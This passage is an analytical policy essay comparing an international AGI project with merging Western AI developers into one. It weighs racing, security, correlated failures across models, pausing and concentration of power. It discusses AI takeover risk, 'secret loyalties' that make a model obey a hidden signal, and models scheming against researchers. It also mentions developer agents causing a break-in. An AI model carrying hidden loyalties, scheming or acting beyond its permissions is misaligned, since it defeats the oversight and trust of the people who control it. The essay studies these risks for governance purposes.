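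Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead takes as its model Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that Intelsat is a better match than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for business rather than science or war. Both notes come from research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue, and the first says that many details of its design are probably wrong.

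| | CERN | Forethought's design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic research | Building AGI and then superintelligence |
| Funding | Contributions based on national income | Investors who share the profits |
| Votes | One for each member country | In proportion to investment |
| Work elsewhere | Unrestricted | Large training runs need permission |
| Results | Published | Owned by the project |

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to chipmaking. Taiwan would not be a founder because its presence might keep China out, but both could join later.

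The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10%, and other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries could vote, so the United States could win any ordinary vote on its own. This is meant to keep decisions quick and make the project acceptable in Washington.

Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If the United States held 52% of the votes, it would still need nearly all of the other founders' 15%, or support from later members. Any four founders could block such a decision.

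The draft treaty weakens this protection, however, because it includes the two-thirds vote but leaves out the separate approval by founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make even major decisions alone. To prevent this, the treaty would need to restore the founders' approval or fix the American share of the votes at 52%.

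Members would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them and could verify that the models wouldn't be able to do much AI research. That limit is close to the size of a 2026 frontier run, so companies could keep building models of roughly today's size. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train models 3 or 10 times as large as anyone would otherwise build. It would therefore speed up AI development at first, to try to gain enough of a lead to slow down later.

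Other features of the design are meant to stop the United States from taking the project over:

- Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
- The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.
- If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the whole.

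Countries outside the project that obeyed the training limit would get some of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members. These terms might persuade a small country, but China has its own models and chip industry, so it could decide that it was better off continuing alone than joining an American-controlled project.

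The United States would need a reason to share control of an industry it already leads. Forethought points to the cost of a single training run, which could reach $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The other eight founders would then contribute $150 billion, while the United States would still pay $520 billion. The other founders would also bring researchers and a secure supply of chips. If the United States refused, they could threaten to restrict access to their markets or withhold chipmaking equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan. Those threats would be risky for countries that rely on American military protection.

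Intelsat began with an interim agreement in 1964, and the permanent one took effect in 1973. Forethought borrows this idea by proposing a temporary treaty that members would replace within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Governments could start before settling every question, but they would put off the hardest negotiations until the project might already have enormous power.

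An international project is the least likely of these routes in the next few years. Trump rejects what he calls globalist regulation, and the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents. Forethought thinks other countries would bargain much harder if they believed AGI was close and feared being shut out. Another note in its series proposes that, if AI crosses capability thresholds defined in advance, the United States pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month would be very little time to create a joint project, so governments would need to have most of the treaty text ready beforehand.

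## What fewer developers would do for safety

Combining developers would remove some of the pressure to hurry, but fewer organisations would then control a very powerful technology. Davidson and Hadshar compare these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought published in December 2024. They imagine one organisation doing all the pretraining of frontier models in the West, which in practice means the United States, after the other developers have merged into it or shut down. Readers on LessWrong challenged almost every step of the argument, and Davidson conceded some points in his replies.

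### Rivalry at home and with China

A merger would end the race between the companies that joined it. Davidson and Hadshar think this may improve safety less than it seems, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, as Amodei assumes in his "race to the top" argument, and it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems.

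A merged project might also be further ahead of China. Suppose the largest American developer has 30% of the industry's computing power. A project with all of it would have 3.3 times as much, equal to about nine months of growth if training compute rises fivefold a year. The project could use that extra time to go slowly when the work became dangerous.

China might respond by combining its own developers. If this doubled its leading company's computing power, the company would gain about five months, cutting the American project's extra lead from nine months to four. Davidson and Hadshar add that China might try harder to steal the models, or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

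Hadshar thinks a merger would alarm China, as a sign that the US considered AGI decisive and wanted to dominate. One commenter replied that a government might combine its developers to make the technology safe, which would send a different signal. Hadshar agreed but thought a merger to beat China was much more likely. Trump's talk of winning the race supports her guess, at least for a merger under his administration.

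### Defending one target or several

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each, and probably more help from the government. Davidson and Hadshar think this would make the model weights harder to steal, but that thieves would have a stronger motive because the project would be a more valuable target. They don't know which effect would matter more.

One commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. In another commenter's example, an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, or a 33% chance of breaking into each of three separate companies. The chance of breaking into at least one of the three is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. To match the single project's 50%, each company would have to hold the attacker's chance of success to about 21%.

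The example assumes that the three attacks succeed or fail independently. If the companies used the same software, one unknown flaw might let an attacker into all three. In the extreme case, the attacker would break into all three or none, and the chance of a theft would be 33%, lower than for the single project.

Hadshar replied that several projects would only need to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project. She expected that the US government could bring between two and five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5, on RAND's five-level security scale. Her estimate is optimistic, given RAND's finding that no one could yet stop the most capable state hackers. But if the necessary help comes from security agencies, there is no obvious reason they could help only one company.

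She also pointed out that a merger could increase the number of people who might be bribed or deceived. Three laboratories with 100 staff each might become one crash programme with 1,000. A commenter thought it fairer to compare projects when their models are equally capable, since a thief would then gain the same from either. That comparison favours the single project, unless it gets there so much sooner that it has less time to build its defences.

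Better security would probably do more to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. Defenses against outsiders also do little to stop a developer's own agents, like those that caused the Hugging Face break-in.

### Whether one project would be faster

John Wentworth, a commenter on the essay, thought it had missed a merger's most important effect, a massive slowdown in capabilities progress. His side of the argument used nuclear fusion as an example. Many fusion projects were running in the 1960s, and researchers were learning quickly. Then funding went mainly to large tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped reactors, and progress became very slow.

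Others replied that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and electronics, so its difficulty may have led to concentration rather than resulted from it. The Manhattan Project is no better a guide, because it started almost from scratch. Neither case involved a government merging several rich companies that were already making fast progress.

Management could matter as much as computing power. A developer makes thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failed training run. One commenter thought a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the best-managed one can take the lead, but a merged company would have only one management team.

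However, a monopoly could have more money to spend on larger training runs. It could charge more for its models, and it could pay researchers less because they would have nowhere else to do the same work.

Whether a slower project would be safer depends on why it is slow. Testing each model thoroughly takes time but should reduce the risk, whereas a project that is slow because nobody can get a decision could also be slow to respond to a warning. Davidson said he didn't favour bureaucracy that reduces competence in every area, though he accepted that extra time for alignment was a reasonable argument for a merger.

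### The chance of an accident

One commenter thought the essay had missed an important argument, which compares building AGI to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and some are not, and a single misaligned one could be disastrous. More projects mean more draws, even if the projects don't race. Hadshar agreed that the argument was important, and Davidson said they had left the debate out to avoid complicating the essay.

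If each of n projects has an independent chance q of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 5%, the risk is 5% for one project and about 23% for five. But developers who use similar methods tend to make similar mistakes, and shared mistakes reduce the difference. Suppose there is a probability c that all the projects depend on the same method, so that they all keep control or all lose it. Otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one accident is then

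cq + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

| Number of projects | Independent (c = 0) | Partly shared (c = 0.5) | Mostly shared (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Five | 23% | 14% | 9% |

The table assumes that a merged project would be as careful as each company it replaced. If it were worse run and had a 10% chance of losing control, it would still be safer than five independent companies, but more dangerous than five companies that mostly shared their methods. The risks would be equal at a c of about 0.72. If instead the end of the race let the merged project take more care and cut its risk to 3%, it would be safer than five companies in every case.

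A merger helps much less if nobody knows how to align such a system. With q at 80%, one project has an 80% chance of disaster, and five independent projects have almost a 100% chance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds roughly this view. MIRI (2025) imagined a single international project under tight controls, with all other development banned, and wrote that "by far the likeliest outcome" was that everyone would die. On this view, a single project is useful only if its leaders use their control to stop development.

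### How different the developers are

The value of c is unknown, but there is some evidence that different companies' models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, the average across 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

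Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as causes. Some of the models may also have seen answers in their training data.

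Decades ago, software engineers hoped that teams writing the same program separately would rarely make the same mistake, so a computer could run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test of this idea by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The paper also cites an experiment with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models achieved less than half of the gain in reliability that independent mistakes would have allowed.

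These correlations look stronger or weaker depending on how much agreement researchers decide to expect from independent models, as Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. If every model misses a question because it is extremely hard, their shared failure is weak evidence of shared methods. None of these experiments measured loss of control, so they support a c above zero but don't show how far above.

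The same evidence weakens the case for several developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models share a blind spot, using one to monitor the other will catch fewer mistakes than one might hope.

Customers would still lose some protection after a merger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every product that depends on it. If hospitals and banks all relied on models from one pretraining run, they couldn't switch to a model from another run when they found a serious flaw.

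### What rivals and dissenters add

Davidson replied that the urn argument also applies to successes. One responsible developer could find an alignment method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. It could also show that careful development is commercially practical, which would leave other companies with fewer excuses. If each of five developers had an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%, compared with 40% for a single project. This advantage would also shrink if the developers shared methods.

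The commenter who had proposed the urn was much less hopeful. They gave an alignment solution a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, evidence of power-seeking a 30% chance, and a good example of safe practice a 20% chance. Companies might also keep a solution secret to stay ahead. And if destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one may not help much.

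Davidson expected one good developer to outweigh one bad one for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world. This is the crux of their disagreement. Today a company can recover from another company's accident, learn from it and repair its own systems, but none of that would be possible after an accident that killed everyone.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Altman matched Amodei's promise on embedded evaluators within about a day, and a merger would remove that kind of competitive pressure. But METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute did much of the work of finding weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, and they could also inspect a single merged project if it let them in.

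Employees would lose the option of moving to a rival developer. A researcher who thinks OpenAI is reckless can move to Anthropic, whose founders also left OpenAI. A company that depends on such researchers has to listen to them. If there were only a single project, resigning would mean leaving frontier research in the West altogether.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests ways to preserve some disagreement within a government project. Separate teams would pursue different approaches to alignment and merge only if one looked particularly promising. Technical staff could also dissent anonymously through a formal channel, with someone else presenting their case. The channel would have to resolve complaints, not just record them. These measures would help, but the same leaders would still set every team's budget.

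### Who would control a single project

A national project would probably answer to the president, unless Congress gave some authority over it to another body. A merged company would answer to its board and largest shareholders, and an international project to its member governments. In each case, a small group could control systems far more capable than anyone else's.

Markets would restrain that group less than they restrain companies now. Today, a developer that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to a rival that sells a similar one. Hadshar expects that a project without rivals could sell weaker models at high prices and keep the strongest to strengthen its position. Other people would then be less able to compete with the project, criticise it or defend themselves against it.

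Elections might not restrain it either. Officials could use the project's AI to shape public opinion or find out what their opponents were planning, and they would have a reason not to leave office, because their opponents would then control the AI. Rulers also normally depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the ruling group, the group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

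Courts can act only when someone brings a case, and outsiders would have little evidence about a secret project. Judges also rely on the government to carry out their orders. A president who controlled both the project and the security forces could ignore a ruling, and the other branches might have no comparable AI to help them resist.

Davidson and Hadshar are especially worried about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases in an AI towards its developers or some other small group. An AI adviser used throughout the government might subtly favour that group, or obey it on a secret signal. A merger would leave fewer independent experts able to discover this. But they concede that a race could also help a conspirator, since a chief executive in a hurry has an excuse to skip the checks.

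Some readers thought this danger mattered much less than losing control of AI. One would rather have almost any human group in charge than an unintended AI takeover. Hadshar replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose a merger reduces that risk by a fifth but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if the initial risk of a takeover was above 25%. Davidson and Hadshar put the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, so on these numbers they should oppose the merger, while someone who puts it at 50% should support it.

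### Safeguards against a takeover by people

People have proposed several ways to limit the power of a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to authorise a board of technical experts to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar favour reliable methods for detecting secret loyalties. They also suggest that the project mainly do pretraining and safety testing, and that other companies adapt and sell the models. Forethought would divide control of the data centres and model weights among several countries.

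| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Board with binding authority | Leaders making dangerous decisions alone | Loyal appointees, or leaders who ignore it |
| Checks for secret loyalties | Hidden control of the models | Inspectors see only some of the models |
| Limits on what the project may do | Monopoly profits and political influence | A later government repeals them |
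| Control shared among countries | One government seizing the project | A secret copy of the weights |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Managers hiding abuses | Staff fear losing the only job in their field |

Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that seemed nearly strong enough to stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A law that limits the project becomes harder to enforce once the project has much better AI than everyone else, which is when the law is most needed. Technical controls such as divided weights are more promising because a leader can't cancel them by decree, but nobody has shown that they would work for a project of this size.

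An international project might be harder for one leader to capture. Forethought expects member countries to demand checks on one another because each fears losing power to the others. It also thinks few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so a group of them is less likely to want this than a single leader is. But this protection depends on the other countries having real control, and the United States would hold most of the shares in Forethought's design.

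Power could also become concentrated without a merger, if one company automated its research and left its rivals behind. To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell competitors the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, those models would be about ten months behind the leader's. Competitors could stay in the race, but more companies would then hold powerful weights that someone could steal.

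### Whether a single project would pause

A single project could pause with less to lose than one company among several. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of China. If it alone stops for three months, it loses its lead over the American rival. A merged project that stopped for the same time would still be about five months ahead of China.

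One commenter gave an example of how having fewer developers might help. If researchers saw early signs that a model was scheming against them, they could investigate before training a stronger one. Their leaders would not have to wonder whether another American company was about to release the same kind of system. Fewer people would need to agree to the pause, though the same people could also end it quickly.

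The longer lead might not make the project's leaders more cautious, because they might also care more about losing. In the 2013 racing model, the safety the leading developer can maintain is proportional to its lead divided by its enmity towards the follower. If enmity stayed the same, raising the lead from three months to eight would allow about 2.7 times as much safety. If American leaders minded losing to China twice as much as losing to each other, safety would rise by only about a third.

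Davidson and Hadshar also argue that if the government created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to stop just when victory seemed close. They would have to tell the public that the programme it had paid for was too dangerous to continue. A company can make that decision more quietly, as OpenAI did with its two-week pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to have rules for pausing before it needs them. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency stop. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe before continuing. Leaders would also need a plan, including diplomacy with rivals, for giving up the goal of building AGI quickly if alignment proved too hard.

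Staff would report every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and after a set increase in effective compute. A comparison of the companies' safety policies found that OpenAI tested after every twofold increase, Anthropic after every fourfold and Google DeepMind after every sixfold. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, those increases would take about three, six and eight months.

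For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run after its monitors raised an alert, so faster warnings could be useful. But the president would still have to be willing to act on them.

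### The case for several projects, and against it

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that merging all Western developers would do more harm than good, because of the danger from concentrated power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, and that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters more than the number of projects.

Their conclusion depends on the alternative being fairly good. They thought regulation could control the race between American companies, and that the government could and would help secure several projects. Two years later, the main national agreement is voluntary, and the companies still decide for themselves when to pause. If Congress can't restrain separate companies, and a single accident could kill everyone, merging them could be worth even a serious risk of abuse. This is the strongest argument against their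 view, and it becomes stronger if an AI takeover is much more likely than they estimated.

The same weakness in government also counts against a merger. One commenter predicted that Trump would put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. A president who calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax is unlikely to create the cautious project that supporters of a merger want. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

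An international project might avoid some of these problems. In January 2026 Forethought tentatively called one led by democracies the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence. Its main reasons were that a monopoly could pause development for a few months at a crucial time, and that the partners would limit any one country's power. This view of a monopoly is much more favourable than the one in the 2024 essay, but it depends on the US government sharing control.

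Developers could also merge into a few projects instead of one. Davidson later became more worried about racing and wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. In the version of the accident example where accidents are independent, going from five projects to two cuts the risk from 23% to 10%, nearly three quarters of the reduction from a complete merger. Two projects would also leave researchers another employer and customers another supplier. They could still race each other, so they would need a common regulator or an agreement that each could verify the other was following.
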